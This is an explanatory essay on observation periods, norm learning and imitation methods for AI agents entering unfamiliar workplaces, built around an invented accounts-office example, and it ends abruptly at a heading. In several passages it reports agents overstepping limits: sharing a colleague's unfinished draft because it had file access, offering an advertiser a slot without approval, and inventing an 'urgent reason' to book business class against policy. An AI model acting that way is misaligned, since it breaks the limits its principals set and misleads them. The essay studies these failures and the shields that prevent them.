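# Observation periods before autonomy for AI agents entering unfamiliar institutions

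## What an observation period is and what it is for

An observation period is a time when an AI agent, new to a workplace or online community, watches what happens there while nothing it produces has any effect. People disagree about whether an agent should have one before it starts work, and how long it should last.

In an invented example of the problem, a wholesaler brings an AI agent into its accounts office to pay suppliers. The written procedure is to check that the invoice matches a purchase order, check that the goods arrived, and then pay. But invoices from one supplier, Calder Packaging, first go to a colleague named Ruth, who looks them over and hands them back. This step isn't in the handbook, the payment software doesn't enforce it, and the newer staff couldn't explain how it began. On its first morning, the agent finds a Calder invoice that matches its order to the penny and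 pays it. By lunchtime, Ruth has gone to the office manager about the payment.

An *agent* here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments, rather than only answering questions. The *host* is the workplace, community or other institution the agent enters, in this case the accounts office. The *operator* is the person or company that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. In the example this is the wholesaler, but it could also be an outside firm whose staff have never seen the office. A *newcomer* is an agent or person who has just entered a host and does not yet know its ways.

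Companies already have this problem. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people at a large technology company that had put a proactive agent into the chats, documents and bug trackers of over 20 teams. One interviewee credited the agent with finding a bug in a way no human would have tried. But the agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. When someone asked a colleague how a poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the draft, which the colleague had not wanted anyone to see yet. It had access to the file and treated that as permission to share it.

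### What people do and what they enforce

A *norm* is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which a host's members uphold through their reactions. A *sanction* is a reaction that marks a breach, and it can be as slight as a silence or as severe as exclusion. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell count mockery, criticism, refusal to cooperate and ostracism as sanctions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often respond to a breach with silence or avoidance and never mention which rule it broke. If Ruth answers the agent's messages curtly for the rest of the week, that is a sanction, but the agent can't tell from it that she is reacting to an invoice.

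A newcomer can't reliably tell what it is allowed to do from what it is able to do. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home worker who has to pick up where to walk without disturbing residents and when anyone may change the television channel. No physical barrier stops the worker from getting these things wrong. Similarly, the payment software doesn't stop an AI agent from making payments it isn't allowed to make.

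What people usually do is also a poor guide to an institution's norms. Suppose that nearly everyone in the accounts office sends payments after lunch, but nobody minds if a colleague sends one at ten in the morning. A newcomer who only counts cases will find this habit as regular as the practice of sending Calder invoices to Ruth, though only the invoice practice is a norm. The difference appears only when somebody departs from a pattern and the others react or don't, so a watcher may never see it in an office where everyone complies. Treating the afternoon habit as a rule is *over-imitation*, the copying of behaviour that others happen to show but that no norm requires. It is harmless unless a payment is due by noon.

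Written rules can mislead in the opposite direction. The handbook might demand a second signature above £500 when nobody has asked for one in years. A newcomer therefore has to work out from behaviour and sanctions which norms the group enforces, and then follow them, an ability that researchers call *normative competence*. (Current agents have only some of it: the best language model in the tests by Li and colleagues finished its task without a breach 55.3 per cent of the time.)

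### Silly rules

Groups enforce some norms that don't protect anyone from a loss, as well as norms that do. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and silly if it does not. A speed limit is important and a dress code is silly. "Silly" refers only to material payoff, and people who live under a silly rule may care about it a great deal.

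Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them; they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching, and was good at working out what makes an arrow fly, would drop the smoked feathers as wasted effort. It would then be in breach of Awá norms. The best evidence is the one man who does things differently, with arrows 2.3 metres long and bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. (The ethnographers took his arrows as one more sign of a man drifting away from the group, so the arrows may not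 be the whole cause.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that groups put effort into "silly rules", which benefit nobody directly, because these rules let members find out at little risk whether the group still enforces its rules. In their model, each member chooses whether to stay in the group or leave. In an encounter under an important rule, an outsider chooses whether to obey it, while one member stands to be harmed and another looks on. If the bystander is a punisher, the outsider complies and the potential victim gains R; if not, the outsider breaks the rule and the victim loses R. With a share θ of punishers, the potential victim's expected gain is θR − (1 − θ)R = (2θ − 1)R, which is positive only when θ is above one half. Members don't know θ, so they estimate it by counting the punishers and non-punishers they meet. Encounters under silly rules add to this count, and members lose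 only the small amount it takes to signal that they would punish.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members each, with a true share of 0.6. Members still guessed 0.6, but only as confidently as if they had made two observations instead of fifty. When nine in ten encounters concerned silly rules, about 75 per cent of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share dropped to 0.4, so that leaving was the sensible choice, groups with many silly rules also broke up faster. These results held only while the rules took little effort to uphold, and where members already knew the true share well, the rules were a burden with no benefit.

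The simulation gives a reason not to dismiss arbitrary customs as noise, though its assumptions are too strong for it to be evidence about any actual office. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

Whether the Calder custom is silly depends on facts that no invoice contains. The custom is important if Calder still bills twice for the same pallets and Ruth catches it. If Calder fixed its billing years ago, the custom is silly, though the office may enforce it just as firmly. The difference matters when an agent cannot satisfy every rule at once, for example because the invoice is due today and Ruth is on holiday. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that gives all enforced rules equal weight will compromise on all of them equally, when it should give up the silly ones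 first.

### Why general training does not cover it

An agent's *policy* is the rule, learned or programmed, that it uses to choose an action in each situation. The accounts agent's policy comes from a model that learned from an enormous amount of text, and perhaps also from *demonstrations*, records of how competent people handled particular situations. In nearly all of that material, an invoice that matches its order gets paid. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it now meets. The shift is especially hard to notice here because the Calder invoice looks like any other.

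A better model would close part of the gap. Important rules tend to differ between places only when something causes the difference, so a model that understands fraud well can guess that somebody should check for double billing. Silly rules can differ for any reason or none, so a model couldn't deduce the custom involving Ruth from general principles, and nobody wrote it down. Unwritten customs like this seem to be normal. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), on AI agents in software companies, cites studies which found that the main barrier for new developers was picking up tacit knowledge, and that technical setup was a lesser one.

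Wynn and colleagues note that norms can also emerge and shift within a single episode of repeated interaction, too fast for a model's training to track. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that an agent must work out the norms when it acts, because nobody can do this for it in advance.

Training can teach a model to expect such customs. A model that has read descriptions of a thousand offices should expect this one to have someone like Ruth, and should look for that person.

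### Three ways to watch

The easiest way for an agent to observe an institution is to read its old mail, files and logs before doing anything else. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this, although its agents had to start work the same day. Each agent took over a job in a simulated organisation, with the firm's handbook, notes on current work and an inbox of unfinished threads. Language models played the colleagues. The simulation was designed so that the agent could learn every expected behaviour from something in it. Averaged over eleven models, agents passed 92.8 per cent of the checks that were difficult for technical reasons and 69.7 per cent of those that were difficult because of the people involved. In one task, the agent was programming director at a television station. In two out of three runs, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot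 before the sales manager had approved it, although it could have learned from a contract in its files that it needed this approval.

An agent can miss a rule that is in the records, or the rule may not be in the records at all. For example, if staff carry Calder invoices across the room to Ruth's desk, the payment log shows only an unexplained delay of a day or so.

Watching live activity means following chats, mail and meetings as they happen. It shows the agent details that nobody files, such as who apologises to whom or how a room goes quiet. It is also slow, because the agent has to wait for relevant events to happen, and some, such as billing at Calder, might happen only once a quarter.

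In *shadow mode*, the agent watches and also records what it would have done with each invoice. A person or a program compares this with what the staff did, but nobody acts on the agent's decision. If the agent recorded "pay now" for an invoice that a clerk took to Ruth, someone can look into the disagreement. An arrangement in which the agent drafts payments for a clerk to approve falls outside the definition, because the clerk sees the draft and may act differently as a result.

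### Two purposes

Hosts can want an observation period for two different reasons. It lets the agent learn the host's norms and who decides what, and it lets the host learn about the agent, especially how far to trust its decisions.

The staff whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed wanted the agent both to know their team and to build a record with them. Their complaints about tagged executives and leaked drafts concerned what the agent didn't know. But one of them compared the agent with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power only after doing them well, and another objected that "it hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Better knowledge of the team would not have met that objection, because the agent would still have had no record with the people there.

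An observation period can teach the agent about the institution without helping the institution decide whether to trust the agent. Suppose the accounts agent spends March reading two years of mail and following the office chat, and picks up the Calder custom, but nobody asks it to make any decisions. On 1 April the agent knows about Ruth, but the office manager knows no more about the agent than she did a month earlier, so she has no new reason to let it pay anyone.

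Now suppose that the agent spends March in shadow mode with a fixed policy, one that does not change with what it sees. Two Calder invoices arrive, the agent records "pay" both times, and the comparison shows both errors. This is useful to the manager, but the agent has learned nothing and will pay the next Calder invoice too unless somebody tells it about Ruth.

If no Calder invoice arrives that month, the agent may agree with the staff on all 400 invoices that do. The manager would then have good evidence about ordinary invoices, which she might easily mistake for evidence about the one that will cause trouble. So a length in weeks is probably the wrong thing to settle first, because a month of observation is worth very little if it doesn't include the case that matters.

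### How human newcomers learn

Research on how people manage when they enter unfamiliar institutions supports something a little different from watching first.

The anthropologist Jean Lave and her co-author Etienne Wenger called the process "legitimate peripheral participation". In their 1991 book, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, they write that mastery "requires newcomers to move toward full participation" in what a community does. They emphasize participation. The newcomer takes part from the edge, typically by doing small, low-risk jobs that the group really needs done. Lave and Wenger also insisted that they were offering a way to understand learning, not a teaching technique, so their work doesn't directly supply an onboarding plan.

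Two of Lave's cases show what the edge must offer for this to succeed. *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* (1996) describes tailors' apprentices Lave studied in Monrovia, Liberia, whose masters served mainly as examples and did little direct teaching. The apprentices learned to make trousers, and also absorbed the social divisions among the people they dressed and the respect due to a master. At least 85 per cent of those who started finished. In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*, Lave contrasts apprentices of this kind with a group of supermarket butchers' apprentices. Their manager put them where they were most useful to him, at a wrapping machine in a separate room, so they took part in the work but could not watch the skilled men cut meat. An agent with access to the invoice queue but not to the office chat is in much the same position.

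Online, a newcomer can often watch unseen, unlike an apprentice. In a text forum, people may read for weeks before they post, a practice known as lurking. In *Understanding Newcomer Persistence in Social VR*, Chen, Bellucci and Jacucci (2026) studied VRChat, a virtual-reality platform where people meet as avatars and cannot watch without being seen. They interviewed 24 active users, 13 of whom described themselves as newcomers. Newcomers commonly kept quiet, observed the experienced users and copied them; one user went at least a hundred hours without speaking to anybody. Watching was only part of how they learned. One user understood the custom of spending time in front of virtual mirrors only after trying it. Another used visual effects several times before someone explained that they can harm players with epilepsy. A third learned what annoyed people by noting whether they laughed, got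 irritated or went silent.

These interviews can't show whether watching helps, because Chen and colleagues left out everyone who quit after trying the platform once or twice, and those people may have watched just as much. But the point about visibility probably applies to agents too. One person Qadri and colleagues interviewed suspected that the team had used its chat less since the agent joined. If so, the agent was watching a quieter team than the one it had come to learn about.

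There are five competing positions on how an agent should begin. The first is that it should watch without affecting the host until it has learned the norms. The second is that it should act from the start wherever mistakes do little harm, because it can learn things from reactions to its own conduct that it can't learn by watching. The third is that it should act in situations it recognises and refer the rest to a *mentor*, a person or system that knows the right action and can answer when the agent asks. The fourth is *staged permissions*, under which the agent may do more without approval as evidence about its conduct accumulates. The fifth is that the agent can start at once if the operator writes down the rules and sets up automatic checks to catch breaches.

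## The case for watching first

A newcomer's mistakes mostly harm the host. When the accounts agent pays a Calder invoice without Ruth's check, the wholesaler may lose the money, Ruth has to chase the supplier, and the office manager has to sort things out with Ruth. An outside firm operating the agent gains from an early start and loses little from an early mistake, so it will probably want to begin sooner than the office would. An observation period means giving up a few weeks of the agent's help. The office can estimate that loss beforehand, but not the harm from wrong payments, because nobody knows yet which customs the agent would break.

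Speed makes this argument stronger for an agent than for a person. A new clerk who misunderstands a custom will usually break it once or twice before someone objects. In the example, the complaint reached the office manager by lunchtime, and by then a fast agent could have processed all 400 of the month's invoices. If an operator runs the same agent in fifty offices, it may also make the same mistake in all of them that morning.

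An agent that only watches can't pay a wrong invoice. It can also learn unwritten customs, because a recording of the clerks at work includes their trips to Ruth.

Companies already collect such recordings. *Skan AI raises $63m to watch staff so agents can copy them* (Dina, 2026) reports on a firm that records how employees work on screen and then builds agents to do the same jobs. Its customers include seven of the ten biggest US banks. *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's Claude Cowork that learns a task from a screen recording that the user narrates, so the agent also gets reasons that the screen doesn't show. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) turned recordings of people at desktop computers into reusable skills, which set out a workflow's rules, how its steps depend on each other, and how to check that the job is complete. Agents with these skills scored roughly 3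 to 11 points higher on two benchmarks than agents without them. These gains are in completing tasks, though, and an agent can complete a task and still offend the people it works with.

### Copying the action

The simplest way to use a recording is *behavioural cloning*. The developer splits the recording into pairs, each with a situation and the action a person took in it. One pair from the accounts office might be "Calder invoice, matches its order" and "take it to Ruth". The developer then trains a model to predict the action from the situation, and the agent does whatever the model predicts. The method works without an explanation of why people act as they do, which is an advantage where customs are arbitrary. An agent trained this way on Awá arrow-makers would smoke the feathers because the men it copied smoked theirs.

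Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when an agent learns by copying an expert, one mistake can lead to more, and the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Suppose that a task has T steps and that a wrong step costs at most 1. In the situations that the experts met, the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε. Until it makes a mistake, it stays in those situations. Once it errs, it may land somewhere no expert ever went, where no demonstration applies, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. An error at the first step can then cost T, an error at the second T − 1, and an error at the last step 1. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

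ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which never exceeds εT². If ε is one in a thousand, the limit is 0.055 for a task of ten steps and 5.05 for a task of a hundred. The task is ten times as long and the possible cost is about ninety times as high. An agent that got back on track after each error would pay only εT, or 0.01 and 0.1.

This is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that there are problems in which the cost really does grow this way. (Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert supply the right action for situations that the learner itself gets into, so the learner has to act.)

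This could happen in the accounts office. Suppose the agent pays a Calder invoice and it turns out that Calder has billed twice. Now there is a refund to claim from a supplier who denies owing it. The clerks never had to do this because they always went to Ruth first, so their two years of good demonstrations don't show how to repair the damage. A shadow trial can measure ε, but it wouldn't show what the agent does after its own error, because the staff's actions create each new situation.

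Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning is more promising than this result had suggested. The older bound treats ε as given, but each demonstration of a longer task contains more steps to learn from, so ε tends to fall as T rises. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one policy covers every step, and that the learner can represent that policy exactly. Under those conditions, with a suitable training objective, the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in the task depends on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies the learner has to choose among, but not on the length of the task. A departure adds at most T to the loss, so the expected loss grows only in proportion to T. They also found that, without further assumptions about the policies, letting the learner question the expert during training cannot improve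 on this in general.

So long tasks alone are not a reason to give up on copying, but the condition that the learner can match the expert is harder to meet. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour everywhere, for example because a robot and a human perceive different things. Such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, and they argue that it has to interact with its environment. An accounts agent that can read the payment log but can't see Ruth's desk has the same problem. If she hands some invoices back with a nod and others with a shake of the head, the agent can read the log for years without learning to do what the clerk does next, unless it can also see the desk or ask.

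### Inferring the aim and the bans

A clerk who knows why the office checks its invoices can handle a double bill without having been shown how. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to give an agent the same advantage by inferring people's aims from their conduct. The algorithm searches for a reward, a numerical score for what happens, under which the observed conduct would be a good choice. It starts with a candidate reward, computes the best behaviour under it, compares that behaviour with what the people did, and adjusts the reward. The agent can then pursue the reward in situations that no demonstration covers.

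Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the extreme case of a reward that is always zero, which makes any behaviour optimal. Researchers therefore add assumptions, commonly that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. People are then more likely to choose courses with higher rewards, but sometimes choose ones with lower rewards.

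The office's aim is to pay its suppliers, and the custom of going through Ruth limits how it may do so. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* takes the aim as known and infers the limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a learner that has to cross a grid. The learner plans the shortest route and finds that the experts took a detour. It marks the part of its route that they avoided as off limits and plans again, repeating this until its route matches theirs. In the accounts office, the shortest route for a matching Calder invoice is immediate payment. The clerks never pay these invoices immediately, so the learner infers that doing so is banned.

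A penalty could explain the same detour, but an agent that infers a penalty may later act differently from one that infers a ban. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the direct route earns 10 and the detour 9, and the experts always take the detour. The direct route may be banned, or it may carry a penalty of slightly more than 1, say 1.1. Suppose the detour then earns only 8.8, as it might when Ruth is on holiday. An agent that inferred a ban still takes the detour, but one that inferred a penalty values the direct route at 10 − 1.1 = 8.9, so it takes that route and pays the invoice. Inferring a ban is safer if Ruth still catches double bills, but a penalty is the better guess if the custom has become a silly rule.

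The agent also has to decide which bans to infer. If it inferred a ban on everything that nobody did, it would fit the demonstrations perfectly but could never do anything new. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by looking for surprising absences. For each possible ban, their algorithm calculates how often people would have done what it forbids if they had been free to. It adds the ban that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything observed, and it stops when another ban would barely improve the fit.

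Researchers tested this by recording how people crossed an empty space, then having 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The algorithm found the obstacle but also inferred three bans where nothing was in the way. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right-hand corner, so that move would have been rare even without the ban.

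The method needs demonstrations that contain no breaches, which few offices could supply. If a clerk paid Calder directly just once, the algorithm can't infer a ban on doing so and may infer a weaker rule instead.

### Weighing candidate rules

*Bayesian rule induction* handles exceptions better. The agent starts with a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. Whenever somebody acts, the agent works out how likely the action would be with and without each rule in force, and uses the ratio to update that rule's probability.

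Suppose the accounts agent assigns a 1 per cent probability to the rule "Calder invoices go to Ruth first". If the rule is in force, a clerk takes the invoice to Ruth nine times in ten. If it isn't, a clerk still does so one time in twenty, for some other reason. Each trip to Ruth then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18. The probability rises to 15 per cent after one invoice, 77 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. At two Calder invoices a month, three take about six weeks. If a clerk then pays one without going to Ruth, the probability falls to 86 per cent, and the next trip to Ruth raises it to 99 per cent.

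This works only if the rule is on the list and the clerks share it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) build the second condition into their agents. Each agent assumes that all the others know and mostly follow the same norms, so it can pool its observations of them instead of working out each one's beliefs separately.

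The method was tested in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually gets polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as staying away from apples in somebody else's territory, while a newcomer with 68 candidate rules observed them. A rule counted as learned once the newcomer gave it a probability of at least 95 per cent. After 300 steps the newcomer had learned 83 per cent of the real norms, whereas earlier systems that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. No agent sanctioned another, so the newcomer learned these norms from conduct alone. This is about the best evidence for watching first that theory and simulation currently offer.

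The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody held. Only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real, which on these averages means that about nine out of thirteen were false. Watching for longer helped it find more of the real norms, but also lowered the share of its accepted rules that were real. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25 per cent of the real norms, but 47 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real.

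Some of the false rules were near-duplicates, such as two rules about the river with different thresholds for dirt. Others came from what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The cleaners never let the river get more than 55 per cent dirty, so the newcomer never saw anybody move when it was that dirty, and inferred that doing so was against the rules. In the same way, an agent in an office that closes on Sundays could conclude that Sunday payments are improper. The newcomer also doubted a real rule. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed, and the newcomer never became more than about 40 per cent confident that the duty existed.

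A defender of watching first can accept that an agent will learn some false rules. An agent that wrongly thinks it isn't allowed to pay on a Sunday will pay on Monday, and the delay usually does less harm than breaking a real norm. But an agent with nine false rules for every four real ones may hold back too often to be much use.

### Bans on things that rarely come up

An agent can see a custom, like taking invoices to Ruth, each time someone follows it, but it can detect a ban only from what people don't do. It therefore needs to know how long it must watch before the absence of an action suggests a ban.

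Suppose that people would do a certain thing in a share q of cases if no norm forbade it. The chance of not seeing it in one case is 1 − q, and the chance of not seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − q)^n. When this falls below 5 per cent, the agent has reasonable grounds to suspect a ban. For small q this takes roughly 3/q cases. In an office that handles 400 invoices a month, the waiting times are:

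| Share of cases in which people would do it | Cases needed | Time at 400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | about two hours |
| 5% | 59 | about three working days |
| 1% | 299 | about three weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | seven and a half months |

An agent that watches learns common bans quickly and rare ones hardly at all. On one invoice in twenty, clerks might be tempted to pay before the goods arrive, and an agent could notice within a week that they never do. An emailed request to change a supplier's bank details might come up only once in a thousand invoices. An agent that watched for a month would most likely never see one, yet mishandling it could cost the firm a year's profit.

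Even the 5 per cent standard is lenient. If the agent starts out thinking that one act in a hundred is against the rules, then seeing 59 cases without an act whose q is 5 per cent raises the probability that the act is banned to only 17 per cent. It takes 147 cases to reach 95 per cent. An agent that applies the 5 per cent standard to a hundred permitted acts can also expect to conclude wrongly that about five of them are banned.

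The orchard's agents picked up some bans very fast, but this is probably not a counterexample. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, where new agents replaced those that died, a life of 50 steps was enough to pass on the ban on eating too many apples. Duties that belonged to a single role faded away even when agents lived for 600 steps. For the apple ban, q was probably high, because the agents wanted apples and could have broken the ban at almost any moment. The ban also applied to every agent, so there were more agents to learn it from.

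The obvious source for q is the agent's general training, from which it knows what clerks elsewhere do with a matching invoice. That can go wrong if this office doesn't do something merely because the occasion never arises. How the agent groups the cases also matters. Calder sends only two invoices out of 400, but clerks elsewhere would pay nearly all such invoices immediately, so an agent that looks at Calder separately needs only two or three. It has to think of sorting by supplier first, when it could equally sort by amount or day of the week.

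### Evidence from other people's breaches

Defenders of watching can reasonably reply that the agent needn't infer a ban from the absence of an action. If a clerk gets a reprimand for changing bank details, that one event reveals the ban. The agent can also read two years of old complaints in the mail archive in an afternoon. Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments, but accept that a sanction is both evidence of a norm and a reason to comply with it.

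However, an agent can see someone get into trouble over a rule only if somebody breaks it, which happens less often the better people keep the rule. Suppose that clerks would do something in 5 per cent of cases if it weren't banned, and that they give in to the temptation one time in fifty. A breach then occurs in 0.1 per cent of cases, so the agent needs to watch 2,995 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. It could have noticed that the behaviour was missing after 59. If the temptation arises in only 0.1 per cent of cases, the agent needs about 150,000 cases for the same chance of seeing a breach.

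The archive helps because it supplies many cases at once. Two years of invoices come to 9,600, which should include nine or ten breaches of the more common ban. If one breach in ten led to a written complaint, the agent would have a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one complaint. For the rarer ban, the chance would be about 17 per cent even if every breach had led to one. If an action has a q of 0.1 per cent, its absence from all 9,600 cases would be conspicuous, provided that the log records actions of that kind. An agent should clearly read the archive before it spends seven months waiting, but it may still miss the rules that staff rarely break or test.

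Li and colleagues designed NormGym, a simulated community with hidden norms, so that at least one resident broke the norm in every learning episode. This gave the newcomer something informative to see. A newcomer to an accounts office can't rely on seeing a breach. Even in NormGym, the models' beliefs improved less after somebody else's breach than after their own, and hardly at all after compliant conduct. Human participants, however, reported making good use of what they saw others do.

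Developers can remove this evidence altogether when they prepare recordings. Liao kept only the demonstrations that were complete and successful. That is sensible if the agent will copy them, and it suits methods that fail if a demonstration contains a breach. But an office that did the same would discard the recording of the afternoon when a clerk paid Calder directly and Ruth came over to complain, which may be the only recording that shows anyone objecting.

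## The case for learning by acting within limits

The accounts agent can find out about Ruth fastest by paying a Calder invoice. Somebody complains by lunchtime, and the agent has a record of the payment that caused the complaint. An agent that only watches has to wait for a clerk to make the same mistake.

An agent that acts can also choose what to find out. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a rule against paying Calder directly, and that staff object to 90 per cent of rule breaches and 2 per cent of permitted payments. If the agent pays Calder directly and staff object, the odds that the rule exists are multiplied by 0.9/0.02, or 45, which raises the probability to 31 per cent. An objection to a second direct payment raises it to 95 per cent. Acting helps the agent learn about things that clerks could do any day but rarely want to do. It doesn't help the agent learn how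 to handle a supplier's emailed request to change its bank details, because acting doesn't make such requests more frequent.

Acting also helps separate norms from habits. Wynn and colleagues think better systems will have to work out whether a group would still have sanctioned a response if one feature had been missing. An agent that acts can change the feature. If everyone in the office sends payments after lunch, it can send one at ten in the morning and see whether anybody minds.

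Some norms apply only to the agent. The clerks may interrupt the office manager five times a day, but the agent can infer little from this about how many messages she will accept from software. If the agent is the first of its kind in the office, it has no other agent to watch.

### Learning from situations the agent creates

A watcher gets no practice in situations that only its own mistakes create, such as claiming a refund from Calder. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the remedy that Ross and colleagues designed, would go as follows in the accounts office:

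1. The clerks handle invoices as usual, and the developer trains a first policy to copy them.
2. The agent handles a batch of invoices with that policy and gets into whatever situations its decisions lead to.
3. A clerk goes through those situations and records what she would have done in each.
4. The developer adds her answers to all the earlier data and retrains the agent on the whole collection.
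5. The agent takes another batch, and the cycle repeats. At the end the developer keeps the policy that does best on test cases.

To see how this can keep the cost of mistakes from growing with the square of the task's length, imagine that the agent does the first few steps of a task and an expert does the rest. Giving the agent one more step matters only if it gets that step wrong, which happens with an average probability of ε. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost when an expert handles everything afterwards. Each extra step then adds at most uε on average, so giving the agent all T steps adds at most

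uTε.

For a task of 100 steps with an ε of 0.001, the limit is 0.2 if an expert can always correct a mistake with a loss of 2 (u = 2), compared with 5.05 for copying. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ε in the first is the error rate in situations the agent itself gets into, and the extra training is there to keep that rate low. The gain also depends on u, which is small if, for example, Ruth can recover a double payment with one phone call. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task even for an expert, u is about as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

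Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space. A program trained only to imitate a human expert kept falling off just as often when given more of the expert's laps, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the program trained only to imitate an expert got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

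Language-model agents have the same problem. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. At each turn either the learner or the expert acted, chosen at random, with the expert chosen less often over time. The expert labelled every turn, including the learner's. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the smaller learner solved 27.3 per cent of the tasks and the larger 29.8 per cent, against 22.9 and 23.4 per cent after plain copying. Much stronger agents exist, so the comparison between methods matters more here than the scores. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had the expert take over from the learner at a random point and finish the job. In one run the learner spent 29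 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. Training on the expert's part of such runs gave relative gains of 13 and 14 per cent over copying.

These gains don't contradict the theorem in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which counts whole tasks. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts single situations that an expert labels, and by that count its interactive algorithm beats copying, provided that recovering from mistakes is easy. Neither count quite fits an office, where the day's work produces demonstrations with no extra work but each label takes up a clerk's time.

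The coding experiments also had two advantages that an office lacks. The expert was a model that could label thousands of turns, and the learner worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the software where bad edits did no harm.

### Keeping the harm down

*Safe exploration* is the problem of learning by trial without causing serious harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described the difficulty. To learn, an agent must sometimes take actions that don't look best given what it knows, but these are also the actions whose consequences it understands least. Common methods at the time picked actions at random or assumed the best about untried ones. In the accounts office, an agent using such a method might learn about payment limits by sending a supplier a million pounds. Amodei and colleagues thought that a little prior knowledge should often prevent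 this. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

One approach is to put a limit on expected harm. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to get a high numerical reward. *Constrained reinforcement learning* adds a separate cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the usual form of the problem:

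maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) its expected total reward, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit. A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the cost is above the limit. The accounts agent might earn a point for each invoice it pays on time and incur a cost for each payment somebody has to reverse. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) applies the idea to agents that browse the web, with requests, delays and failures as the costs.

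A limit on average cost can still permit a rare, large loss. A policy with a one-in-500 chance each month of losing £50,000 has an expected cost of £100 a month, so it satisfies a £100 limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a stricter method. The agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, compares the total with its budget, and can fall back on a safe policy. In the office, the safe policy could be to leave the invoice for a clerk.

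A *shield* checks an agent's individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets the agent choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The agent is otherwise free to do as it likes. The shield has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. Similarly, a shield that stops the wholesaler's account from going overdrawn may have to block a payment today because wages go out tomorrow.

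Shields now exist for language-model agents. With *AgentSpec* (2025), an operator writes rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm any transaction above a certain amount. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also describes a shield. Language models translate a written manual into formal rules, and before each action the shield checks whether the agent could still finish the task properly afterwards. If not, it blocks the action and suggests another, since an agent whose actions are only blocked may keep trying the same one. In the paper's travel-booking example, agents without the shield often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. Small open models with the shield complied better than commercial models without it.

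### The limit presupposes the rule

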